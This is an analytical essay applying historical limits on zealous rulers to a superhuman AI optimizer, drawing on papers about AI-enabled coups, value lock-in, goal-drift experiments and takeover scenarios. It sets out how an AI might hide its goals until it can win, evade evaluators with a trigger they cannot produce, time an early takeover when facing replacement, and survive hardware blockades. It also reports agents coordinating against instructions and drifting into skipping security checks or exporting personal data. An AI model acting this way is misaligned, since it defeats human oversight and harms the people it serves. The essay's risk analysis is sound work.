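Outsiders have to win a fight, and a weaker group of them may try to make up in numbers what it lacks in quality. In 1916 Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published a simple model of such a fight. Red has R units and green has G. Each red unit destroys r green units in a given time, and each green unit destroys g red ones, so red loses units at the rate gG and green at the rate rR. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one rate by the other and integrates, which gives a quantity that stays constant throughout the battle:

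rR² − gG²

Each side's strength is its quality per unit times the square of its numbers, because a larger force fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets. Red wins if its strength is greater than green's at the start. Having twice the numbers can therefore offset up to four times the quality. In MacKay's example, red has twice as many units but each green unit is three times as effective, and red wins with half its force left. If green units were exactly four times as effective, both sides would dwindle together and neither would win. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) also works out this case.

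By the Khmer Rouge's own figures, Vietnam had ten times as many soldiers as Cambodia. Under the square law, each Cambodian soldier would have needed to be a hundred times as effective as a Vietnamese soldier to make the fight even, so Phnom Penh radio's target of 30 kills for each soldier was far too low.

The larger side loses its advantage if it does not fight together. If green can split red into two equal halves and fight them one after the other, green wins with 58 per cent of its force left. Members of a coalition therefore need to attack at the same time, and a zealot does best to deal with them separately. Hitler instead attacked the Soviet Union before he had beaten Britain.

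The evidence for the square law is weak. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, report that it fits the American forces at Iwo Jima in 1945 almost perfectly, but two rival formulas also fit that battle well. None of the basic Lanchester laws matched the daily losses at the tank battle of Kursk in 1943. *Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel* gives a formula for past land battles in which attackers lose more men the more they outnumber the defenders, whereas in Lanchester's model they would lose fewer.

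MacKay concludes that the best-fitting formula varies too much between battles to predict the next one. Estimates from one range of battles imply that strength rises with numbers to the power of 0.7, rather than with their square. A side with twice the numbers would then offset only about 1.6 times the quality in its opponent.

MacKay also thinks the square law may fail when a small force is vastly superior. Such a force always has targets, while its opponents can't use all their units at once. Strength may then rise only in proportion to numbers. Suppose one side has ten times the units and the other has fifty times the quality. Under the square law, the larger side wins by 100 to 50. Under a linear law, the better side leads by 50 to 10, at least in the early stages. The square law is therefore least reliable when a coalition faces a far superior opponent, which is when it most needs the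 advantage of numbers.

### What each stop assumes

The models deal with removal by insiders and defeat by outsiders. For the other three stops, the assumptions below come from the case histories.

| Stop | What it assumes | Where the assumption failed |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | The ruler needs helpers who fear him, can organise without discovery and expect to win | Yezhov in 1938, who expected to die but had no safe way to organise |
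| Defeat by outsiders | Opponents who are strong enough together exist, and they fight before the zealot can beat or deter them one by one | North Korea, which deters invasion |
| Retreat by the leadership | The leaders can see that the campaign is damaging something they value more than the campaign | Nazi Germany, whose leaders wanted the deaths |
| Death and succession | The ruler is mortal and cannot pass on both his aims and his authority | Iran in 1989, where Khomeini's institutions outlived him |
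| Exhaustion of means | The campaign uses up people, money or supplies that the regime cannot replace or do without | North Korea in the 1990s, which fed its guards first and accepted foreign food |

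## Coups, death and doubt applied to a superhuman optimizer

Advanced AI could remove several of the weaknesses that coups, successions and retreats rely on, but the effect depends on whether the zealot is a human who uses AI systems as his soldiers, police and clerks, or an AI that takes orders from nobody. The human zealot would still have a human body and mind, and therefore some weaknesses that an AI zealot might never have.

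### A ruler who can do without people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI systems better than top human experts could let a ruler stop depending on other people, because he could replace his soldiers and officials with machines loyal only to him. Strikes would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs. He could even replace the allies who had helped him take power.

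He would not run short of recruits. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 a single company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers, if AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does. The range is wide mainly because estimates of the brain's computation differ by a factor of ten thousand.

If a ruler's guards were all machines, plotters would have nobody useful to recruit. His colleagues could fear him as much as the deputies of 1794 feared Robespierre and still have no way to act. Most of the small army outside the city hall deserted Robespierre in one evening, partly because the men were tired and hungry. Robots with enough power and clear orders would have stayed.

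Davidson and colleagues do not expect AI systems to be loyal to rulers by default. They expect pressure to make such systems obey the law, especially in armies, but worry that a crisis could weaken that pressure. In one of their scenarios, a government trains robot soldiers to obey both the law and the head of state, then rushes to deploy them without settling which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders. The scenario requires robots that can fully replace soldiers and AI far more capable than anything available when their report came out in April 2025.

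A ruler would also need time to replace his army with robots, and until he finished he would still depend on the people he was replacing. Generals who saw the robots arriving would have a strong reason to stage a coup while they still had troops. If the coup model is right, this period would be unusually dangerous for the ruler. He could reduce the danger by offering the generals comfortable pensions, which would cost him little if AI had made the country rich.

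A dictator guarded by machines would depend on whoever built them. Davidson and colleagues warn that the head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to himself. Each generation of systems could then build the same loyalty into the next, until some of them reached the army. If the dictator bought these systems, the company's head could use them to depose him without persuading a single officer. The dictator could test the machines first, but he might not find the hidden loyalty if the company had much better AI than his inspectors.

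Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers and to let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. The law would then preserve a ruling coalition even after technology had made it unnecessary. These rules would have to be made early, because a strong enough ruler could cancel many of them.

A ruler could also take power with AI systems that were loyal to nobody and only pretended to share his aims. Davidson and colleagues think such systems might later seize power for themselves, in which case the zealot would be an AI.

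### Copies as a ruling coalition

An AI zealot would need helpers too, at least to run the power stations and factories it relied on, but it could fill most of these jobs with copies of itself. Whether the copies might form a faction depends partly on the AI's goal.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines whether advanced AI could keep one set of values in force for millions of years. They point out that copies of a human mind could come into conflict because each would pursue its own happiness. Copies of an AI that cared only about the size of the grain harvest would not have this conflict, and each would accept its own deletion if that produced more grain. A copy that placed no value on its own survival would also not fear a purge, so it would lack the motive that drives plotters in the coup model.

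In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that Stalin could upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AI to imitate it closely, and then fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered. But Stalin wanted to be in charge himself and was quick to suspect anyone who might want the same, so copies of him might agree about socialism and still fight over which of them should lead. The argument works better for an AI whose goal does not refer to the AI itself.

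In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman argued that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of copied minds whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In a later talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to AI programs and compared such groups to social insects. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson restated the general case that coordination can bring huge gains, shared values make it easier, and groups lose little by sharing them. This is a prediction about which groups would win in the long run, and a particular set of copies could still come into conflict with one another before then.

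AI agents can already organise against their instructions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had coordinated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. This ability could be as useful to a faction of copies as to an AI ruler.

An exact copy at least starts out with the original's goal, but a smarter successor might not. People who build AI face the alignment problem, which is how to make a system pursue the goals its makers intend. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2023) that an AI building its own successor would face the same problem. He thinks the improved AI would threaten the original in the same way that smarter-than-human AI threatens people, so most AIs that could improve themselves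 would have very good reasons not to. He adds that they could not count on undoing a mistake, because a successor with a different goal would want to keep it.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, arguing in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Some improvements also pose little risk to the AI's goal. Running the same program on more computers should not change its goal, and an AI with a very simple goal may find it easier to check that a successor shares it.

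Salib's argument is strongest for an AI that can design a better mind but can't yet inspect one. Such an AI might delay improving itself, or build a successor that turned against it, which is the closest equivalent to a ruler's disloyal generals. This would probably protect people only temporarily, because the AI could first work on learning to inspect minds, and it would start with more access to its own workings than any ruler has to his colleagues' thoughts.

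### Death as a brake

MacAskill calls death a "natural brake" on the persistence of values and power structures. The evidence on its strength is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age.

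Caplan and Sandberg could both be right, because most dictators lose power before old age can remove them. The earlier example of a ruler with yearly risks of 3 per cent from insiders and 1 per cent each from foreign armies and illness shows the difference:

| Dangers eliminated | Remaining yearly risk | Chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 8% |
| Illness | 4% | 13% |
| Insiders | 2% | 36% |
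| Illness and insiders | 1% | 61% |

Perfect health alone would help him very little, but it would help much more if loyal machines had already protected him from his colleagues. Hanson similarly argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to an earlier book by MacAskill, that immortality is far from enough to make values stable or to produce a takeover. This is a good objection to relying on immortality alone, but MacAskill's later essay combines immortality with institutions that AI would enforce.

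A human zealot who still expected to die could leave such an institution behind. Hua Guofeng promised to uphold whatever Mao had decided, but he could not ask Mao about anything new. MacAskill suggests that a ruler could train an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, keep copies of it in several places, and reload the original whenever a dispute arose. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means.

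A ruler who stored his own mind would have to choose which version to keep. A copy of Mao from the summer of 1958 might well have condemned the grain imports of 1961. The living Mao could change his mind, but a regime that always deferred to the copy could not have followed him.

An AI zealot would not age, and it could move to new hardware when the old hardware failed, but its goal might still change.

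### Keeping a goal from changing

Finnveden and colleagues begin with the easiest part, storing the goal without errors. They suggest storing it in a whole mind, which could be an AI or a digital copy of a human brain, because a written text leaves too much unspecified and a mind can answer questions about new situations.

Computers can protect stored data by keeping several copies and using the majority value. Suppose each copy of a digit has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage. With three copies, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 3 in 10,000. With five, it is about 1 in 100,000. More efficient codes give similar protection with much less storage. The same method works for calculations if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer. A fire or an earthquake could damage every copy in one building, so the copies also need to be far apart.

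Error correction keeps a goal from changing by accident, but an AI that acts in the world also has to learn, and learning might change its goal even if every computer works perfectly. Finnveden and colleagues propose several defences:

- Operators could frequently reset an AI to a state they had already tested. For an important decision they could start a fresh copy of the original and tell it only what it needed to know.
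- Copies with less experience could supervise those that had to learn more, and block any action that looked catastrophic.
- Many copies with slightly different backgrounds could judge the same question separately and take a majority vote. The operators could give them the arguments in different orders, to check that the order made no difference.

If an argument kept changing the copies' values, the institution could stop its systems from encountering it. At the extreme, the institution could halt philosophy, or all technological progress.

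A human zealot could use all of this to keep his machines loyal, and an AI zealot could use it on itself. Human institutions have only crude equivalents. For example, nobody could restore a Soviet official to the opinions he held in 1937, or ask ten copies of him whether he had changed.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such stability is feasible and say little about whether anyone would choose it. They assume that someone has solved at least a simple version of the alignment problem. They are confident about storage and surviving natural disasters, but less confident about preventing drift, because they can't rule out every source of it.

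Their main doubt is whether an AI's values can be separated from the rest of its mind. People's values seem to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, all of which change with experience. If AI minds work the same way, nobody could freeze the values and let everything else learn. Voting among copies would not solve this, because it removes only random drift. If an experience would change every copy in the same way, they would all vote for the change.

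Frequent resets also make a system worse at some long tasks, because it loses what it has learned. A zealot with no rivals could tolerate being slow and ignorant, but one with capable enemies would have to let its systems learn and accept some drift.

### How well current agents keep to a goal

Researchers have begun to measure goal drift in AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks using tools. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage the investments of an imaginary company. Each model was told either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the firms it invested in. It then received news stories and emails that pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. The drift score was the fall in the share of the budget going to investments that suited its assigned goal, compared with a run without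 pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent would score 0.2, and the maximum was 1.

With simple instructions, models told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and models told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Scores fell sharply when the researchers also told each model that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other.

Arike and colleagues also tested whether a means could turn into an end. They told the models to pursue profit for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, then return to the original goal. Most models drifted more the longer they had pursued profit. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though after the longest profit phases it sometimes failed to sell all the shares it no longer needed.

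The models most likely drifted because they copied patterns in their own past behaviour. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with an equally long stretch of meaningless text, most of the drift disappeared, so length alone did not explain the drift. When they replaced the models' past replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense examples. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

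*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 rounds. It used firmer instructions and a slightly different score, so its numbers are not directly comparable with the earlier study's. But GPT-4o mini, which was also in the earlier study, still drifted under the new conditions, so the newer models really were steadier.

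Newer models were less steady when they took over from a weaker agent. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 rounds, then had each newer model continue from its records for ten more. Several kept drifting, and some seemed to identify the correct goal but did not pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across all the trading experiments. Most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of sicker uninsured ones. An AI that hands work to a successor may therefore pass on its drift along with its goal, though how much seems to depend on the task.

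Menon and colleagues also changed a model's official goal halfway through a run. Two of the models, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, consistently kept pursuing the old goal. Context can therefore make an agent keep a goal as well as abandon it, and in either case the agent tends to continue what it has been doing.

Another experiment suggests that values from training also affect the direction of drift. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents a rule and a series of 12 programming tasks, and ran each condition ten times. The existing code contained comments arguing against the rule. When the rule was to skip a security check to save time, GPT-5 mini broke it more and more often, and in every run by the ninth task. When the rule favoured security, comments against it had little effect.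 Another agent, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted away from protecting privacy and exported personal data that it was supposed to anonymise under its rule.

This kind of drift could make a human zealot vulnerable. Some soldiers who at first obeyed orders to kill civilians later grew disgusted, and AI soldiers might drift from a cruel order towards values their makers had trained into them. To counter this, the zealot could reset the machines often or train them himself. An AI zealot would be less vulnerable, because the values it drifted towards might be the zealous ones.

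Drift can also make an agent wasteful without making it kinder. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task. One example is an answer-checking agent that rejects correct answers because it gives too much weight to its own role. Some of Mao's local officials went wrong in a deadlier way by exceeding their execution quotas.

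These experiments test whether agents follow written instructions in short simulations, so they provide little evidence about whether the values a model acquired in training would change over years. Researchers also lack an agreed way to tell drift from sensible adaptation, such as changing priorities after new intelligence arrives, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026).

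Steadier agents are more useful, but Menon and colleagues point out that they could also be more dangerous. An agent that loses track of its goal is poorly suited to a long deception, so a steadier one may be better at deceiving people. It may also be harder to correct.

### Which half of a retreat carries over

A leader can give up a method, as Mao did with the Great Leap, or a purpose, as Kim Jong Un did with reunification.

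A superhuman optimizer should be much better than Mao at giving up a failing method. It would estimate the harvest more accurately, and it would not defend a worse plan out of pride. Mao treated Peng Dehuai's letter at Lushan as an attack, but an optimizer would use it as information about the harvest. If its goal had been a rich and powerful China, it would probably have abandoned the Leap in the winter of 1958–59, before most of the deaths.

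This would save lives only where the deaths got in the way of the goal. The famine defeated Mao's purpose because he needed the peasants' labour, but an optimizer with robots to do the farming would have no such reason to feed anyone. If it needed the peasants' land for its goal, a famine might be useful to it. And if its goal was to kill a particular group, as the Nazi leadership's was, better information would help it find the survivors.

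A capable optimizer might also retreat only for a while. Stalin called off his assault on the peasants in 1930 and resumed it the following year. An optimizer that expected resistance might pause until it was stronger, and people would find it hard to tell whether its purpose had changed.

Being good at choosing methods would not make an optimizer give up its purpose, because it judges each possible change by how well the change serves the goal it already has. If an AI that wants to collect as much grain as possible considered caring about farmers instead, it would ask whether that would bring in more grain, and the answer would usually be no. It might fully understand people's objections and still have no reason to agree. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some people become kinder as they learn more, but they doubt that a serial killer who became smarter and more disciplined would necessarily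 become kinder.

Finnveden and colleagues mention that this could be wrong if there are moral truths that any sufficiently thoughtful mind would discover and act on. Institutions that took philosophy seriously might then end up behaving in similar ways wherever they started, and an AI zealot might reason its way out of its zeal. But it would have to keep thinking about ethics even when its goal gave it a reason to stop, and then act on its conclusions. Nobody has shown that intelligence alone would guarantee either.

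A human zealot with AI servants could still have real doubts. He wants things besides his ideal, and he can feel shame or get tired. The AI could help by giving him accurate reports, since it has no career to protect, but a ruler who trained it to please him would get false ones, like the inflated harvest figures Mao received. The AI could also remove much of what makes rulers reconsider. MacAskill notes that a global dictator would face no pressure to justify his views and need never hear an opposing one.

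MacAskill also thinks that people may eventually be able to edit their own beliefs, and that a religious zealot might choose to make himself unshakeably certain that his religion is true. A zealot who feared that his faith might weaken would have a reason to do so while he was still sure.

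## Coalitions, defeat and exhaustion applied to a superhuman optimizer

Military defeat or exhaustion can stop a zealot who never doubts. Foreign armies overthrew Hitler and Pol Pot, who both kept their convictions. Khomeini wanted to keep fighting but ran out of tanks and volunteers. Neither requires the zealot to change his mind or his colleagues to turn on him, so either might work on an AI that runs on loyal copies and never reconsiders its goal.

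### The case that nobody could stop it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world depends mainly on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition takes decades, many projects will go through it together and none will be far ahead. If it takes days, a project with a lead of only a few months may finish the transition before the next one begins it.

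Bostrom also asked whether anyone would use such an advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not use them to take over the world. He suggests that people hold back partly because they are satisfied with less than everything and because a leader who seized that much power would have to worry about rivals on his own side. An AI with a single unlimited goal and loyal copies might have neither reason to hold back. In his takeover scenario, the AI behaves well while it is weak and acts openly only when it expects to win, a change he calls a treacherous turn.

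Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare the contest to a chess game against a much stronger program. The human player can't predict the program's moves but can predict that it will win. They also tell a story in which an AI called Sable escapes from its developer and releases a disease. Enough people survive to keep the economy running until robots can replace them.

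Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* examines whether an institution could keep power if it already had uncontested military and economic dominance and could make as many loyal AIs as it liked. These AIs would do every essential job, so people could threaten the institution only by attacking it, and it could assign an AI to watch each person.

Watching everyone would have been far too expensive in 2022. Eight A100 chips, which together probably match or exceed the computing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion, roughly seven times the world's output. But Finnveden and colleagues say the price of computing has fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade. Ten years at the fastest rate would cut the annual cost to about $2.3 trillion, though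 at the slowest rate it would still exceed $100 trillion. They also expect AI to make the world much richer. And the institution might need far less surveillance, because it would mainly have to stop people from building powerful weapons, building a serious rival or escaping into space.

This argument starts after the contest is over. To get that far, an AI would have to win, and the case that it would win relies on four premises:

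- It has a very large lead in ability over everyone who might oppose it.
- It hides its intentions until its opponents no longer have time to combine.
- It does not provoke a stronger enemy too early, as Pol Pot did by raiding Vietnam.
- It can do without human workers and supplies, or can get them despite human opposition.

The premises can partly make up for one another. For example, an AI with a large enough lead might not have to hide.

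### How far ahead one AI could get

No company has such a lead today. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

The value of a few months' lead depends on how fast AI is improving. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a paper from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. It is doubling about every 3.6 months.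 At that rate, a company with a three-month lead has models that can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival's models can. With a six-month lead the tasks are about 3 times as long, and with a one-year lead about 10 times.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated value of a lead depends only on the doubling time, so it is more reliable than the 27-hour figure. However, if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time might be biased too.

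These measurements mostly concern software tasks whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI that needs people to choose its research directions can't easily advance without them.

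Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told reporters that these results did not surprise him. He and Arvind Narayanan had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, much as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that an intelligent AI would not automatically be powerful, and that people who used AI would become more powerful too. They want governments to make institutions more resilient, so that no single failure or attack is catastrophic.

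The history of electricity is good evidence about how quickly people adopt a technology, but it tells us less about an AI that acts for itself. Such an AI would not have to wait for a hospital to rewrite its procedures or for an old manager to retire. It would still have to test its plans in the physical world, where crops take time to grow and factories take time to build. Those delays would slow it down, but people might still be unable to keep up.

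A small lead could also grow if AI speeds up AI research. According to Newsroom America, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Suppose a company three months ahead doubles its pace, so that its task lengths double every 1.8 months while its rival's still double every 3.6. Within a year, its advantage in task length grows from a factor of 1.8 to about 18. The rival would probably use AI in its own research too. The estimate is hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

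People still decide when to train the next model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic put off the first main stage of training by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work. At METR's rate of progress, the length of tasks that AI can complete grows by a factor of about 1.3 in six weeks, so the delay was a real sacrifice in a close race. It is evidence that a company can restrain itself, but because nothing resisted the delay, it is little evidence of whether anyone could restrain an AI that did not want to be delayed.

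The delay also shows a problem with relying on close competition. Rivals a few months apart can check one another, but each has a reason not to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He instead proposes laws to slow the whole industry, including speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. If such limits worked, they would make it harder for one AI to pull far ahead.

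### A coalition of AIs

If no developer pulls far ahead, the world could be multipolar, with several AIs of comparable power. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 74 per cent chance that the arrival of transformative AI would be multipolar. In such a world, an AI that tried to take over would face opponents about as capable as itself, much as Germany did from 1941. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones.

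Such a coalition would protect people only if some of its members were loyal to them. The Soviet people gained from having Britain as an ally against Germany, even though Britain was not fighting to protect them. People might not gain in the same way from a war between AIs if none of the AIs cared about them. If the developers had used similar training methods, one flaw in those methods could leave all the AIs disloyal.

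The AIs might also make peace with each other in a way that harms people. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people who disagree could jointly design an AI to carry out a compromise between them, then give it the military power to enforce it. This would keep either side from breaking its promises once it became stronger, which is an old problem with treaties. AIs that had seized power could use the same method to divide the world. The Allies of 1941 had no way to merge their aims like this, and their alliance soon broke up. A coalition of AIs could last much longer, but that would help people only if its aims were good for them.

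A human coalition could use the method too, and its members would have good reason to. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1 per cent, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. It gives a dictator who had the technology and tried to make his rule permanent only a 5 per cent chance of success. The 5 per cent figure is of limited use here because it concerns human dictators and assumes resistance that a superhuman optimizer might be able to prevent.

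Even a dominant AI might have one weakness that a coalition could exploit, its cybersecurity, which is the area Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about. An attack that would do limited damage in a world of many separate systems might do damage everywhere if one institution ran everything. For example, copies of one AI could all have the same security flaw. The AI could reduce this danger by running several different designs, but it would then have to make sure they all shared its goal. It would also need more capable AI than any opponent had, because its guards might not understand what a cleverer opponent was doing.

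### Hiding until it is too late

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an AI could get into a position to take over just by behaving well. Companies and regulators rarely give a new system control of anything important until it has proved reliable in less risky work, and they can restrict its access whatever its goals are. More people are also starting to examine AI companies from the inside. Amodei wants outside evaluators with the same sort of access as employees, and says Anthropic has begun to work with some.

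A good record in low-risk work would not expose Bostrom's AI, because that AI would behave well until it could win. Evaluators would have to convince it that it could win when it could not. Finnveden and colleagues describe a case where this might be impossible. The two prime factors of a very large number are hard to find but easy to check by multiplying. An AI could therefore behave well until someone showed it the factors of a number that its evaluators could not factor. Because the evaluators could never produce those factors, no ordinary test would reveal what the AI would do when it saw them.

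Reading the AI's internal computations could reveal such a plan, if testers understood them well enough. Finnveden and colleagues think testing works best when the testers are at least as capable as the AI they are testing. People testing a superhuman optimizer would be less capable than it. They could use many slightly weaker AIs to check it, but would then have to trust those AIs.

Current agents are easier to catch than Bostrom's AI. METR worked out how agents had coordinated their attack on another company in 2026, though only afterwards. An attempt that people detected and survived might lead governments to act before a more capable AI tried again.

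But a warning does not guarantee a coalition. Germany announced in 1935 that it was building an army forbidden by the Treaty of Versailles, and sent troops into the Rhineland the next year. Its future enemies saw this but did not combine until 1941, after it had conquered much of Europe. An AI could similarly gain power openly if each government thought its rivals were a more urgent danger. People might even willingly give it control because it was useful and they did not want to fall behind.

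### Why fanatics tend to lose

The writers who blame fanaticism for most deaths from mass violence are still fairly optimistic that fanatics will lose in the long run. They argue that fanatics have trouble finding allies, because they tend to treat fanatics of other creeds as enemies and moderates as corrupt. They argue that fanatics also reject evidence that contradicts their beliefs and drive away talented people, as Nazi Germany did when it persecuted Jewish scientists.

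There are exceptions to these patterns. Stalin and Hitler cooperated for almost two years, and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons and kept up with the West militarily for decades. The paper explains that fanatical governments often allow practical thinking in areas that matter for power, and steal what they cannot invent. It also notes that fanatics have some advantages, since they have fewer moral limits, may be willing to spend far more on weapons, and make threats that people take more seriously.

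Germany's nuclear programme is a weak example. The claim is that it failed partly because the Nazis rejected "Jewish physics", meaning relativity and quantum mechanics. Some Nazi physicists campaigned against both, but Werner Heisenberg, one of the programme's leading scientists, had helped invent quantum mechanics and defended it. Shortages, scientific mistakes and a lack of urgency better explain the failure. The Islamic State is a clearer example. It defended Dabiq, a Syrian town of little military value, because a prophecy placed a final battle there.

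Some of these handicaps come from dogmatism and would disappear if the zealot had perfect judgment. Others come from having an extreme goal and would remain:

| Handicap | Main cause | Would a superhuman optimizer share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting evidence | Dogmatism | Probably not, since it would need accurate beliefs to reach its goal |
| Driving away talent | Dogmatism and hatred | Hardly, because it would keep useful people and could copy its own skilled workers |
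| Reckless attacks | Overconfidence, though some goals require war | Less often, but it might act early if it expected people to replace it |
| Lack of allies | Mostly the goal | Yes, if others knew its goal and it still needed them |

A goal that leaves nothing for anyone else gives everyone else a reason to resist, however sensibly its holder behaves. Hitler had this problem, and a superhuman optimizer with an unlimited goal would have it too once others understood the goal. The optimizer might promise them a share, but they would expect it to take that share back when it became strong enough.

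An optimizer may be easier to bargain with than a fanatic, at least for a while, because fanatics often see any compromise as a betrayal. Suppose an AI cares only about how much land it controls, and values each extra hectare equally. If it has a 40 per cent chance of winning all the land in a war and otherwise gets none, it should accept a guaranteed half. The bargain would become unsafe when the AI's chance of winning rose above 50 per cent, unless its opponents had found a way to hold it to the agreement.

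An AI with good judgment might still act early if it expects to be replaced. Suppose it has a 20 per cent chance of taking over now and would have a 60 per cent chance in a year. If its developers have a 50 per cent chance of replacing it before then, waiting gives it a 30 per cent chance overall, so it should wait. If they have an 80 per cent chance of replacing it, waiting gives it only a 12 per cent chance, so its chances are better if it acts now, even though it will probably fail. Frequent replacement could therefore provoke early attempts that people can defeat. But an AI that expected its successor to share its goal would have much less reason to hurry.

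### Chips, power and repairs

Exhaustion would be easiest to bring about while AI still depends on human labour. Data centres need electricity and cooling from equipment that people build and maintain. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on thousands of suppliers. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of those chips. A government that controlled a few key factories could make it very hard for an AI to get new hardware.

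Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, most of them because of confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of the interruptions, and staff had to step in significantly only three times, though technicians still had to replace broken parts.

Some shortages would also take effect much faster than others. Cutting the electricity would stop a data centre almost at once, unless it had its own supply. Cutting off new chips would take years to have much effect. If 10 per cent of an AI's working chips failed each year and it could not replace them, it would still have 59 per cent after five years and 35 per cent after ten. It could spend that time learning to make its own. A blockade of chips would therefore work best against an AI that was still small and needed to grow.

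In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei responds to the objection that AI has no body. He says AI could take over existing robots, such as self-driving cars, or design and build new ones. It could also pay or manipulate large numbers of people. People already do a lot of work for employers they have never met.

This last point weakens the protection that human labour seems to offer. The soldiers who left Robespierre knew whom they were deserting, but a technician who replaces a faulty chip may not know that the data centre's customer is an AI, since the work would look the same if the customer were a bank. Human dependence on AI would also make a shutdown harmful. If hospitals and banks used the same data centres as a dangerous AI, switching off those data centres would hurt the people trying to stop it, and governments might hesitate until they were certain.

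An AI would run out of means, as Khomeini did, only if people recognised the danger, agreed to withhold what it needed and kept to the agreement for long enough. Outside help can undo this kind of pressure, as it did in North Korea's famine, and an AI might find one country or company willing to sell it power and parts. An AI with robots that could mine, build and repair as well as people would not need sellers, so this vulnerability is probably temporary, though nobody knows how long it will last.

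### Conquests by the stronger side

Some writers on AI risk point to conquests in which nobody stopped the stronger side. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. These writers argue that if modest advantages in weapons and organisation could overcome such a difference in numbers, a far more capable AI could do the same to humanity.

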